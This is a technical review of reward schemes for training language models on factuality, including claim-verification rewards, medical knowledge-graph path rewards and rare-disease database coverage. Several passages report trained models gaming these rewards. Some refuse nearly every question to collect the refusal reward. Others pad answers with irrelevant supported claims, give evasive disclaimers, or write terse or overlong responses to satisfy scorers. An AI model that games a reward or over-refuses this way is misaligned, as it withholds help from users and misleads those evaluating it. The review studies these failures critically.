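| Reward | True and documented | True but undocumented | False and contradicted | False but undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
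| KnowRL, after a wrong answer | Raises the share | Lowers the share | Lowers the share | Lowers the share |
| CorVer | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 to +0.1 | −0.2 |
| FSPO | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Binary RAR | No loss | No loss | Whole response gets 0 | No loss |

FSPO gives undocumented claims a zero, which is milder than a penalty, but a model can still earn more by replacing a true but undocumented claim with a documented one. Only Binary RAR removes this incentive. However, it also lets a model invent details without penalty on any point the documents don't cover, and it relies on its verifier to tell claims the documents don't mention from claims they contradict.

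Judging the whole response at once favors shorter responses. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, a response with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49%. The model writes without access to the passages the program will retrieve, so the reward favors omitting any uncertain claim, whether or not it is documented.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. This removes the penalty for missing evidence without requiring the whole response to be free of contradictions. It led the model to add correct but less relevant statements, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell.

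Rewards based on supported claims can encourage the same kind of padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can inflate a factuality reward with irrelevant answers. Its own reward, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, adds terms for detail and relevance:

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2\,J$$

Here *J* is a language model's rating of how well the response answers the question. Amatya and colleagues trained one model with the relevance term and one without it, and the two behaved similarly. When prompted for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model trained without the term produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the first term, and the relevance term could have added at most 0.1 for a better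 answer.

When few documents mention a topic, this reward favors changing the subject over stating an undocumented fact. However, Amatya and colleagues did not find that training made models change the subject more often. Among the models that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the model trained with the relevance term had the lowest rate. They trained that model for only about a tenth of the published number of steps, so longer training might have had more effect.

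### What the trained models stop saying

On short questions, models trained with KnowRL or Binary RAR give fewer wrong answers mainly because they refuse more often. The table shows results on SimpleQA and PopQA before and after training. SimpleQA is a set of difficult factual questions, and PopQA asks about entities of varying popularity. The first row gives Ren and colleagues' figures as quoted by Fan and colleagues, and the second comes from Amatya and colleagues' test of the published KnowRL model on 500 questions.

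| Model and reward | Test | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B, KnowRL | SimpleQA | 2.3% → 2.0% | 76.3% → 60.3% | 21.3% → 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, KnowRL | SimpleQA | 1.8% → 0.4% | 88.0% → 6.6% | 10.2% → 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% |

Ren and colleagues report that the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, but this measure excludes questions the model refused to answer. In Amatya and colleagues' test, accuracy by the same measure rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

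KnowRL's refusals have little to do with gaps in Wikipedia. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect 3*p* − 1 from the answer part if it attempts an answer, against a certain +1 if it refuses. Refusing therefore pays whenever *p* is below two thirds. The fact part changes this slightly. If a share *f* of the claims in the reasoning has support, attempting an answer pays when

$$p > \frac{2-f}{3-f}$$

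In the example about Voss, *f* is 0.5 and the model should answer only if it is at least 60% sure. If Wikipedia mentioned Hartl, *f* would be 0.75 and the threshold would fall to 56%. A missing entry slightly increases the incentive to refuse, but a model that gets about 2% of SimpleQA right should refuse nearly every question under either threshold.

Training settings also affect how often a model refuses to answer. When Amatya and colleagues used the full KnowRL recipe, the model refused about 0.2% of questions during training. With a higher learning rate, or without the preparatory training stage, it ended up refusing at least 97%. In Fan and colleagues' longer KnowRL run with Qwen3-4B, the trained model refused 26,868 of 40,964 test questions (about 66%).

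Binary RAR had a clearer effect on long answers. Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned to leave out what it was unsure of, rather than to say less in general. But a claim counted as correct only if the retrieved text supported it. If 30% of the unsupported claims were true, as in the comparison between Wikipedia and the web, the shorter biographies left out about five true claims each. This estimate is rough because that comparison used a different model and different evidence.

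The model could still produce the answers it had stopped giving to short questions. When Chen and colleagues required it to guess, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. For long answers, a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, was important. With a weaker penalty, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses.

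CorVer gives a refusal the same −1 reward as a wrong answer, and the models trained with it did not start making fewer claims. Fan and colleagues trained six models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All six improved on all five factual tests, with average gains of 4.6 to 11.3 points. They also used a version of FActScore to check Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning on another 1,000 questions. The number of claims in that reasoning rose from 1,543 to 1,698, while the number of unsupported claims hardly changed, from 251 to 255.

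The models also improved on little-known entities. On PopQA, average accuracy rose by 7.0 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 12.3 points for the most popular quarter. The smallest gain on the least popular quarter was 1.5 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. A reward based on how often things appear together in Wikipedia evidently didn't stop the models from answering questions about obscure subjects. But PopQA has an answer key, so these figures don't show whether the models stopped making true claims that are missing from Wikipedia.

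Two of Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that penalising missing evidence too heavily reduces accuracy. Raising the penalty for a zero count from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia test, from 66.2% to 62.8%. Scoring each sentence by its least-documented pair, instead of its first, lowered accuracy to 61.3%, perhaps because Wikipedia covers secondary details thinly. Both versions still did better than training without the corpus reward, which gave 59.6%. The smallest penalty they tried was 0.1, so the effect of having no penalty is unknown.

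### Whether unsupported claims are usually false

Fan and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their design. They checked 700 sentences that Llama-3.1-8B had written. Of those whose pair never occurred together in Wikipedia, 76% were false, compared with 19% of those whose pair occurred together at least 20 times. A zero count also caught errors that a language-model judge accepted, such as a wrong postal code for Ronkonkoma, New York.

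The other 24% of the zero-count sentences were true, so about one in four of CorVer's heaviest penalties was a mistake. Dropping every zero-count sentence would remove about three false claims for each true one, which is worthwhile unless a true claim does more than three times as much good as a false one does harm. Most readers of a biography would probably accept losing some true claims on those terms, though someone looking for leads in an archive might not.

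Refusals look even better on these figures, but both models were wrong so often that they had few correct answers to lose. On PopQA, Binary RAR removed about 18 wrong answers for every correct one it lost. For the published KnowRL model on SimpleQA, the ratio was 407 to 7, and the model would have done almost as well by refusing every question.

The defence depends on the model's accuracy. In Amatya and colleagues' biographies, the web supported about 43% of the untrained model's claims, and Wikipedia articles contained about 42% of those. If the web-supported claims are the true ones, about 30% of the claims missing from Wikipedia are true. If a model's claims were instead true 95% of the time, roughly the rate Hu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1's statements, and Wikipedia contained the same share of the true ones, 92% of the claims missing from Wikipedia would be true. A reward that penalised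 missing evidence would then mostly penalise correct claims.

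## Rewards taken from medical knowledge graphs

FActScore and methods based on it check claims one at a time. Some developers of medical models instead compare a chain of reasoning with a path through a knowledge graph, and often generate the question from the same path. A model that reaches the right answer through sound reasoning can then receive a lower reward than one whose reasoning follows the recorded path.

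### One path, one question

Most of this work uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of medical vocabularies that the US National Library of Medicine has maintained for over three decades. The UMLS gives each concept a single identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same node, and it links concepts by relations such as "causes" and "may treat".

In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) turn a graph drawn from UMLS and a drug database into exam questions. A program picks a starting concept, favouring those it has used least, and takes a set number of random steps without visiting any concept twice. One path in their paper runs from diabetes to kidney disease, which diabetes makes more likely, and then to anaemia, which kidney disease can cause. A language model then turns the path into a multiple-choice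 question about an imaginary patient. The question connects the first concept to the last and has one correct option and several plausible false ones.

Suppose the question describes a tired woman with long-standing diabetes, the correct option is anaemia, and the record for this question links the two only through kidney disease. Another sound route to the answer is that many people with diabetes take metformin, which can cause vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause anaemia. The graph may contain those links too, but a reward that uses this record treats the kidney disease path as the only valid one, so even a perfect graph would not prevent the error.

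### What the metformin route earns

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, train a model with such a reward. If the path has *n* concepts and the model's reasoning mentions *k* of them, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \phi \cdot \min\left(1.2\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.3\,[k \ge 2],\; 1.5\right)$$

The answer part is 0.1 for the correct option and −1 for any other. The bracket equals 1 if the reasoning mentions at least two of the path's concepts and 0 otherwise. The factor φ shrinks the path part when the text is repetitive. The cap of 1.5 has no effect, because 1.2 and 0.3 add up to 1.5.

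The table gives the rewards for a two-step path, like the one from diabetes to anaemia, and a three-step path. It assumes no repetition and counts each concept as one item, although the actual program counts words.

| Response | Two-step path | Three-step path |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, names every concept on the path | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct, names only the first and last | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Correct, names none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
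| Wrong, names every concept on the path | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, names none | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A correct answer that takes an entirely different route therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong answer that mentions every concept on the path. This will be rare, because the question and its options usually contain the path's first and last concepts, so a model that discusses them will mention both. The metformin route, for example, gets 1.2.

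But the gap between 1.2 and 1.6 matters more than its size suggests, because Kansal and Jha generate only two responses to each question. GRPO then always gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their rewards are. If one response reasons through kidney disease and the other through metformin, training pushes the metformin response down as hard as it would push down a wrong answer. The same response would get +1 if it were paired with a wrong answer that earned less than 1.2.

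The path part also doesn't measure how the reasoning connects the concepts. A response gets the same credit for mentioning the woman's kidney disease and her anaemia whether it explains the link between them or denies that there is one. Because the program compares words, "renal failure" may earn nothing where the path has "kidney diseases". A list of synonyms could fix this matching error.

One of Kansal and Jha's examples shows why a model might do well to leave the recorded path. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, struggles to eat enough during chemotherapy. The question is what matters most in choosing a treatment to improve her nutrition and muscle mass, and the correct answer is the risk that anabolic steroids would harm a pregnancy. The recorded five-step path passes through brain tumours and the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide, which have little to do with this patient.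 The trained model mentions neither and gets the answer right by noting that such steroids can cause birth defects. This was a test question, but under the training reward the response would have earned at most 1.2 out of 1.6. The response also describes a 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age", an error that the reward could not have detected.

### How much the path reward adds

These rewards are attractive because they make supervising reasoning cheap. Paying doctors to mark each step of thousands of responses would be expensive, while a program can compare a response with a stored path for almost nothing. Rewarding only the final answer is cheaper still, but it can leave the reasoning poor. AlphaMed-8B, a medical model trained this way, gets 75.4% on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. When three language models judged its reasoning, it scored as low as 0.98 for logical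 coherence. MedCEG, a model trained with a graph reward, had the same accuracy and averaged 8.64 across five qualities of reasoning. The comparison comes from MedCEG's developers.

Kansal and Jha trained Qwen3-14B in two stages on 24,660 questions made by Dedhia and colleagues' method, with paths of one to three steps. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions to 19,660 of the questions, then applied GRPO with the path reward to the other 5,000. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on all 24,660 without reinforcement learning. Their test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions with paths of two to five steps, so neither model had trained on paths of four or five steps.

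The model trained with rewards answered 83.6% of the test correctly, compared with 76.0% for the model trained without them. Its lead was 7.5 points on four-step questions and 11.1 points on five-step questions. It was most accurate on five-step questions, at 89.3%, and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, much larger general models whose accuracy levelled off or fell as the paths got longer.

Kansal and Jha credit the path reward with the gains on long paths. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the gains could also come from rewarding correct answers. They separated the two only on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and without a breakdown by path length:

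| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Answer only (1 or 0) | 79.5% |
| Answer only (0.1 or −1) | 79.5% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.0% |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.2% |

Rewarding answers alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the path reward contributed another 2.7 points. The path reward did almost as well alone, even though it never checks which option the model chose. However, combining it with an ordinary answer reward left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha call that combination unstable. Because results varied this much and each setting has only one figure, the 2.7 points could partly be luck. When they skipped the fine-tuning stage, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3 points at every training size they tried.

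### Support from a region of the graph

A more forgiving reward accepts support from anywhere in the relevant part of a graph. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph of lung medicine with 59,038 concepts and 164,308 links. A language model extracted the facts from guidelines, exam material and curated sources, and clinicians reviewed them. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 15,147 worked examples, including 3,569 from real patient records, and then trained them with GRPO and this reward:

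$$R = 0.50\,\frac{s}{5} + 0.25\,\frac{N_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{claims}}} + 0.25\,\frac{N_{\text{valid}}}{N_{\text{steps}}}$$

Here *s* is a score from 0 to 5 for how well the diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. The middle term is the share of medical claims in the reasoning that the graph supports. The last term is the share of reasoning steps whose relation has a type and direction that the graph allows, such as an examination leading to a diagnosis.

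A correct diagnosis earns 1.00 if the graph contains all the reasoning behind it, and 0.50 if the reasoning is sound but the graph contains none of it. The latter could earn up to 0.75 if the scorer accepts unrecorded steps whose type and direction are allowed, but Zeng and colleagues write that unsupported claims lower both terms.

A completely wrong diagnosis also earns 0.50 if the graph supports all the reasoning. With the same support, a diagnosis with a mark of 2, which the marking guide reserves for answers with clear problems of direction, earns 0.70. A poor diagnosis with documented reasoning can therefore score higher than a correct one with undocumented reasoning.

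The middle term counts a claim that uses a synonym as only half supported, so the reward includes a matching error. Synonyms are common in this field. Zeng and colleagues sorted 232 mismatches between the model's diagnoses and the reference diagnoses and found that 83 were equivalent terms, such as "pulmonary infection" for "pneumonia".

The instructions for the language model that generates Lung-R1's training questions include the rule "Do not infer non-existence from graph absence." The reward, however, gives an unsupported claim the same zero as a false one, even though it doesn't label the claim false.

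Lung-R1 has a good test. Its 300 diagnosis cases come from patient records, so the graph did not determine which diagnoses could appear. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's average diagnosis score from 3.77 to 4.3575 out of 5. Reinforcement learning then moved it only to 4.3583, so the graph reward had no measurable effect on diagnosis. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 67.2% to 67.6% during reinforcement learning, a gain of one question in 250, and the average for written answers about lung medicine rose from 4.30 to 4.42. The diagnosis test scores only the diagnosis, so it can't show whether the model has stopped using sound reasoning that the graph lacks.

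### Why a fuller graph can make things worse

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, build a separate graph for each training case. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an explanation, which they keep if it reaches the right answer. Three other models extract links from the explanation, and a link enters the graph if at least two of them find it. A program then keeps only the links that lead to the answer and removes shortcuts, such as a direct link from A to C when the graph also links A to B and B to C. The model in training earns credit for the right answer, for reproducing the graph's concepts and links, and for joining the links into one chain. It gets no credit for a direct step from A to C, even if a doctor would do the same.

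The reference here is one model's explanation of one case. For cases taken from published reports, Mu and colleagues found that the explanations contained, on average, 82% of the report's key evidence, so nearly a fifth was missing before the program removed anything.

Putting more into each graph does not necessarily solve the problem. When Mu and colleagues used the unpruned graphs for the reward, performance collapsed. They suggest that too much supervision stifles the model's exploration. The reward formula may also contribute, because MedCEG's reward measures how much of the graph the response reproduces, and every added link is one more thing the model has to mention. Lung-R1's support term instead measures how much of the response the graph supports, so adding true facts to the graph can raise a response's score but not lower it.

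Kansal and Jha's reward works like MedCEG's. Adding metformin and vitamin B12 deficiency to the list of expected concepts would lower the reward for a response that reasons only through kidney disease. To credit both routes, a developer would have to store them separately and score each response against the closer one, which neither team does.

MedCEG still provides some of the better evidence for graph rewards, because Mu and colleagues tested it on questions from outside the training sources. Reinforcement learning raised scores on three such tests by 0.7, 4.4 and 2.6 points over the fine-tuned model it started from. They also report that rewarding only answers gave marginal gains.

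*Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the route less strictly but the answer more strictly. A language model extracts a graph from specialist texts. Each question is made by hiding one concept in a chain of three, and the hidden concept is the answer. For a question about a drug for pneumonia, the only accepted answer might be amoxicillin, although doxycycline is also a treatment. A matching answer earns 6 points, the right format up to 0.75, and the reasoning up to 1, scored by a language model using a checklist. The reasoning earns nothing unless the answer matches, so a well-reasoned "doxycycline" gets at most 0.75 out of a possible 7.75.

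There is good reason to withhold the reasoning reward from wrong answers. When Yuan and colleagues removed this condition, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chinese medical exam questions fell from 78.5% to 72.2%, and it wrote increasingly long responses to satisfy the checklist. Kansal and Jha's reward has no such condition, so a wrong answer can earn 0.5. Adding the condition would prevent this, but it would not help a model that reaches a correct answer by a route the graph doesn't record.

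### Training a model to judge paths

The rewards described so far all score a model's own responses to questions. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, instead trained language models to judge whether a path in UMLS fits a patient. They identified the medical concepts in 326 notes on intensive-care patients and followed every path of up to two steps from those concepts. A path counted as correct if it ended at a diagnosis doctors had recorded for the patient, and as incorrect otherwise.

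These labels assume that the list of diagnoses is complete and that every sound path has at most two steps. If a patient's list has anaemia but not the vitamin B12 deficiency that caused it, a path ending at the deficiency counts as incorrect. A sound three-step path to anaemia never appears. The labels can also accept a wrong path, such as one through kidney disease to anaemia when the patient has healthy kidneys.

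Khatwani and colleagues tried five versions of the task and eight training methods on three open models. Some combinations produced models that judged paths well, but the skill transferred poorly to summarising patients' diagnoses and answering medical exam questions. Faulty labels are one possible cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Medical knowledge graphs may also reflect biases from the clinical fields and patient populations behind them, according to *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, which uses UMLS paths to help models with diagnosis.

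Kansal and Jha reply that transfer was weak because the models had no curriculum teaching them to combine simple facts into longer chains, and that their own training overcomes the problem. Their method does differ in an important way, since it scores reasoning directly against the graph and needs no trained judge. But their evidence comes entirely from ICD-Bench, whose questions are drawn from the graph, so it doesn't show whether the method fixes the weakness Khatwani and colleagues found on tasks from outside the graph.

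### When the test comes from the same graph

Kansal and Jha take their training questions, rewards and test questions from one graph, "to ensure consistency between training and evaluation". Every correct option in ICD-Bench is therefore based on a path in the graph. If a medical fact is missing from the graph, the question generator cannot build a path on it, and a model's score does not fall if it has stopped using that fact.

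A test drawn from the graph could hide a large loss of accuracy outside it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the graph covers 70% of the reasoning doctors need, and that a model is right 76% of the time both inside and outside that part. Training raises its accuracy to 84% inside and lowers it to 60% outside. Its overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 points, to 76.8%, but the test shows a gain of eight points. Nobody has measured the real figures for ICD-Bench, and accuracy outside the graph could just as well rise.

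Such a test can also mark correct answers wrong. The language model that writes the questions has to invent false options, and it sees only one path. If an option it considers false is correct for a reason that isn't on the path, a better-informed model may choose it and be marked wrong. This might explain some of the general models' difficulty with long paths, which can become as unrelated to the patient as the one in the Ewing's sarcoma case. Lack of practice could also explain it, since Kansal and Jha's model had trained on more than 24,000 questions in the same style and the general models presumably had not.

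Kansal and Jha checked whether their model had memorised parts of the graph. Only 1.0% of test questions shared a full three-link chain with a training question, and accuracy was slightly higher on questions that shared no links (82.0%) than on those that shared three (78.4%). This is good evidence against memorisation. But the questions with no shared links also came from the graph, so the check does not cover knowledge missing from it.

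Dedhia and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on their questions improved on medical tests from other sources, though they did not train it with a graph reward. Yuan and colleagues applied the same question-writing method to their own medical texts and trained Llama models on the output, with less favourable results. Across three outside medical tests, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.2% to 63.7%, and Llama-3.2-3B's barely changed, from 55.9% to 56.1%. These results may understate the method's benefits because a rival team implemented it and the texts were in Chinese, which may have suited the Llama models poorly.

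## Rare-disease databases and diagnostic systems

Programs that help doctors diagnose rare diseases compare a patient's symptoms or genes with databases compiled from the medical literature. These databases have many gaps, because most rare diseases have few patients and few published descriptions. A gap can push the right diagnosis far down a program's list or keep it off the list. Geneticists reanalyse old, unsolved cases with newer databases, which gives an idea of how many correct answers the earlier versions lacked.

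### What the databases record

Orphanet, run from the French research institute Inserm, keeps a list of rare diseases with names, codes and definitions. Its data service, Orphadata, links the diseases to genes, symptoms and ages of onset. The list had 6,527 disorders in July 2025 (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026, *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*). To qualify, a disorder must affect no more than 1 in 2,000 people, and the literature must describe at least two unrelated people who have it, or two relatives if the genetic cause is clear. A new disease is therefore not on the list when its first known patient is seen. Since 2020, Orphanet has added about 123 disorders a year and withdrawn about 44, so a program that uses a five-year-old copy lacks roughly 600 disorders.

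Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM) describes human genes and inherited conditions in free text. It had about 9,000 entries on conditions in June 2019, according to *Gene- and Disease-Based Expansion of the Knowledge on Inborn Errors of Immunity*. At its usual rate of about 200 new entries a year, it would now have around 10,500.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary for symptoms and other abnormalities, such as seizures or an unusual blood result. A companion file, the HPO annotations, lists which symptoms occur in which diseases. Most of the programs discussed below rely on this file.

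The fourth resource, Mondo, merges the disease lists of the others and records which entries refer to the same disease. It has 23,214 classes of human disease and marks 16,378 of them as rare.

### Why the counts differ

People often give the number of rare diseases as about 7,000. Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues argued in *How many rare diseases are there?* (2020) that the real number could be much higher. They combined the major lists in Mondo and counted only the most specific terms, so "tetralogy of Fallot" was included but its parent category, "congenital heart disease", was not. This gave 10,393 diseases. Miller reported in *List of Rare Diseases Tops 10,000* (2022) that the nonprofit RARE-X had counted 10,867, or 11,792 with subtypes and parent disorders.

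| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Orphanet, 2025 | Rare disorders, without subtypes | 6,527 |
| Haendel and colleagues, 2020 | Most specific terms in the combined lists | 10,393 |
| RARE-X, 2022 | Rare diseases, without subtypes and parent disorders | 10,867 |
| Mondo, 2026 | Classes marked rare, including subtypes | 16,378 |

Much of the difference comes from whether each list counts related conditions as one disease or several. Variants of the gene PIK3CA cause several conditions that differ in symptoms and treatment, and Haendel and colleagues argue that these should count separately. Some lists leave out chromosomal disorders, and others leave out diseases caused by toxins. The definition of "rare" varies too, and so does prevalence by region. Kawasaki disease affects 1 in 324 young children in Japan but at most 1 in 6,500 in Europe. The Mondo team found that only about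 35% of the diseases marked as rare in Mondo are rare according to every authority it draws on.

Haendel and colleagues report that, of their 10,393 diseases, 6,370 appear in three or more sources and 4,023 in only one. Those figures account for every disease, which would mean that none appears in exactly two sources. That is hard to believe, and the 4,023 may be the diseases found in fewer than three. Even so, a large minority of rare diseases are missing from most of the major lists.

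A diagnosis can therefore be absent from a list because nobody has described the disease, or because the list's editors count it as a subtype, a common disease or part of something else. A verifier that checks only one list can't distinguish these cases. Lucano and colleagues found an exact OMIM equivalent for 3,319 of Orphanet's 6,527 disorders, so a verifier that looked for an exact OMIM match to an Orphanet diagnosis would find none for 49% of the disorders. Some of these are real diseases that OMIM would not be expected to list because they have no genetic cause.

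### Symptoms, genes and ages of onset

A disease can be on the list and still have few details recorded. *ChronoMedKG* (Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues, 2026) counts about 8,600 diseases in the HPO annotations, though some may be counted twice because the file covers OMIM and Orphanet diseases separately. Orphanet classes 4,715 of its disorders (72%) as genetic, including some whose gene is unknown. The HPO's table links 5,250 genes to diseases.

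Age of onset has the least coverage. Orphadata lists it for 5,796 diseases and the HPO annotations for only 1,429. Most of these entries are broad, such as "childhood", and apply to the disease as a whole. For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, Orphadata lists an onset between 1 and 5 years. Patients usually develop heart disease between 10 and 18, so a program that compared a 14-year-old's new heart symptoms with the listed range could wrongly count them against the diagnosis.

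Ahmed and colleagues tried to fill these gaps from the literature. They used language models to extract statements about diseases, including when each symptom appears, from about 2.5 million abstracts and papers. They included a statement in their graph, ChronoMedKG, only if at least two models extracted it from the same document, which reduced 13 million statements to 460,497. The graph has timing information for 8,935 diseases. For 6,250 of them, no age of onset appears in Orphadata, the HPO annotations or a collection of patient records. Of those 6,250, 1,657 have an Orphanet code.

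The figure of 6,250 may be somewhat too high. The paper gives 8,935 both as the number of diseases with any kind of timing information and as the number with an age of onset, so some of the diseases may have a stage, such as "after loss of walking", but no age of onset. Some may also have an age of onset in Orphadata under a name that the researchers' program failed to match.

To check accuracy, they compared their age ranges with three existing references:

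| Reference | Diseases compared | Range falls inside the reference's | Counted as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphadata | 2,563 | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| HPO annotations | 365 | 18.6% | 92.6% |
| GeneReviews | 116 | 56.9% | 86.2% |

The last column depends on a generous definition of accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues reasonably accept a range for one symptom that goes beyond a coarse range for the whole disease, as with Duchenne. But they also accept ranges that are off by a whole stage of life (15.6% of the Orphadata comparison) or distorted by one bad extraction (5.7%). Counting these last two kinds as errors would reduce the 92.7% to about 71%.

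None of these references covers the 6,250 new diseases. Three language models checked a sample of 100 for whether the quoted text supported the age range. They reached a usable verdict on 91 and found support for 80 of these, or 87.9%. This tests how well the graph reflects its sources, without testing the sources' accuracy. Two of the three models had also done the extraction. Only 1.6% of the statements in the graph come from more than one paper, and clinicians have not reviewed the new entries at scale.

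ChronoMedKG is also far from complete. It has timing information for 2,685 of the diseases that the older references cover. Orphadata alone has it for 5,796, so a verifier that used only ChronoMedKG, the newer and larger source, would lack timing information for at least 3,111 of those diseases, which is more than half.

Adding ChronoMedKG's data to a prompt helped language models answer questions about onset. Three models had each failed 20 to 35 of 147 questions. With the graph's data, they got 47% to 65% of the failed questions right, compared with 17% to 29% with the HPO annotations. But they also got 40% to 51% right with PrimeKG, a medical graph that contains no ages of onset. Much of the gain may therefore come from other information about the disease, or from a second attempt. Overall accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.1%.

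### One patient, with and without the entry

Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, describes a diagnostic system whose first stage is a symptom-matching score. In slightly simplified form, the score for disease *d* is

$$\text{Score}(d) = \frac{1}{|G_d|} \sum_{h} \sum_{g} \frac{IC(h)}{n_g}$$

Here *h* runs over the patient's symptoms, and *g* over the genes through which the HPO's table links *h* to the disease. *IC* is a weight, larger for symptoms few diseases share. *n_g* is the number of diseases that gene *g* causes, and |*G_d*| is the number of genes that connect the patient's symptoms to the disease.

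In an invented example, a girl has seizures (weight 3), an enlarged liver (4) and twisted, brittle hair (8). She has disease A, which causes all three. Disease B causes seizures and the same kind of hair, but not an enlarged liver. Each disease has one causal gene, and that gene causes no other disease.

| What the database contains | Score of A (correct) | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
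| All the facts | 15 | 11 | A |
| No record that A affects the hair | 7 | 11 | B |
| No gene recorded for A | None | 11 | B |
| No entry for A | None | 11 | B |
| All the facts, and a second disease for A's gene | 7.5 | 11 | B |

One missing symptom is enough to rank the wrong disease first. A missing gene link removes disease A completely, even if the database lists all its symptoms, because this score counts symptoms only through genes. Some diseases have no single gene to record. Among patients from a German clinic for inflammatory diseases, many of them autoimmune, the score left 51% of the correct diagnoses outside its top 30.

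The last row shows a fault in the formula. If researchers discover that A's gene also causes another disease, A's score halves, although nothing about the girl or disease A has changed. The formula divides by *n_g* to stop genes with many diseases from dominating. When Chen removed this division, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first rose from 22.7% to 36.3%.

The patient's chart can have gaps as well. Chen's system reduces a disease's score by up to 39% if the chart lacks distinctive symptoms that at least 80% of people with the disease have. If hair problems are that common in disease A and the doctor never examined the girl's hair, A loses points even though she has the symptom. A chart that recorded "hair examined, normal" would be much better evidence against A. Orphanet can record that a disease never causes a symptom. *Data Schemas*, a guide to Orphanet's files,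 lists the frequency band "Excluded (0%)" for such symptoms, so a program can distinguish them from symptoms that nobody has recorded.

### How often the symptom is missing

Chen tested the system on RareBench, a public collection of 1,122 patients with known diagnoses. In an analysis of why one component failed, Chen found that only 37% of the patients' recorded symptoms appear in the database under their own disease. Not all of the other 63% are missing entries, because patients also have symptoms unrelated to their rare disease, and a chart may use a more specific term than the database does. But a program that treated every unlisted symptom as evidence against a diagnosis would count most of these patients' symptoms against the correct answer.

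Another of Chen's comparisons gives a rough idea of how much an entry helps the matching score. One part of RareBench consists of 370 patients from published case reports, and the HPO's editors take many of their annotations from such reports. For 199 of these patients, the annotations for their disease cite the patient's own report. The matching score ranked the correct disease first for 31.7% of these 199 patients and 15.2% of the other 171, and in the top 30 for 79.9% and 55.0%, respectively.

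Chen treats this difference as a flaw in the test, because the database already contains some of the test patients. The difference also indicates how the score would perform on a new patient who, like the 171, has no report in the database. The two groups have different diseases, so the missing reports may not account for the whole difference.

### Repeat analysis of unsolved cases

About 40% of families with a suspected genetic disease receive a diagnosis from gene sequencing, according to *One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)*, a paper on a tool for finding patients with similar conditions. Some of the rest have a condition that no single gene causes, and some have a change in their DNA that the test couldn't detect. In others, the change is visible in the data, but nobody has yet connected it with a disease.

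These last cases come close to a natural experiment because the laboratory reanalyzes the same patient's stored genetic data a few years later, when the databases have grown. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a review of 29 studies in which 10% of unsolved patients gained a diagnosis after roughly two years. In *Genomic Reanalysis of a Pan-European Rare Disease Resource Yields New Diagnoses*, systematic reanalysis solved 506 of 6,004 families' cases (8.4%). *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reports a rate of 11.6% among the families with neurological or neuromuscular conditions.

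Reanalysis also benefits from better software, so these totals don't measure gaps in the databases. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) separates the causes. It describes Talos, a program that automatically reanalyses stored genetic data. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind Talos, explains in *Talos* that the program takes links between genes and diseases from the database PanelApp Australia and evidence on individual variants (differences in a person's DNA) from another, ClinVar. The researchers ran Talos on data from 4,735 undiagnosed people and found 241 diagnoses.

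| Reason for the new diagnosis | Patients | Share of new diagnoses | Share of all 4,735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly recorded link between gene and disease | 78 | 32% | 1.6% |
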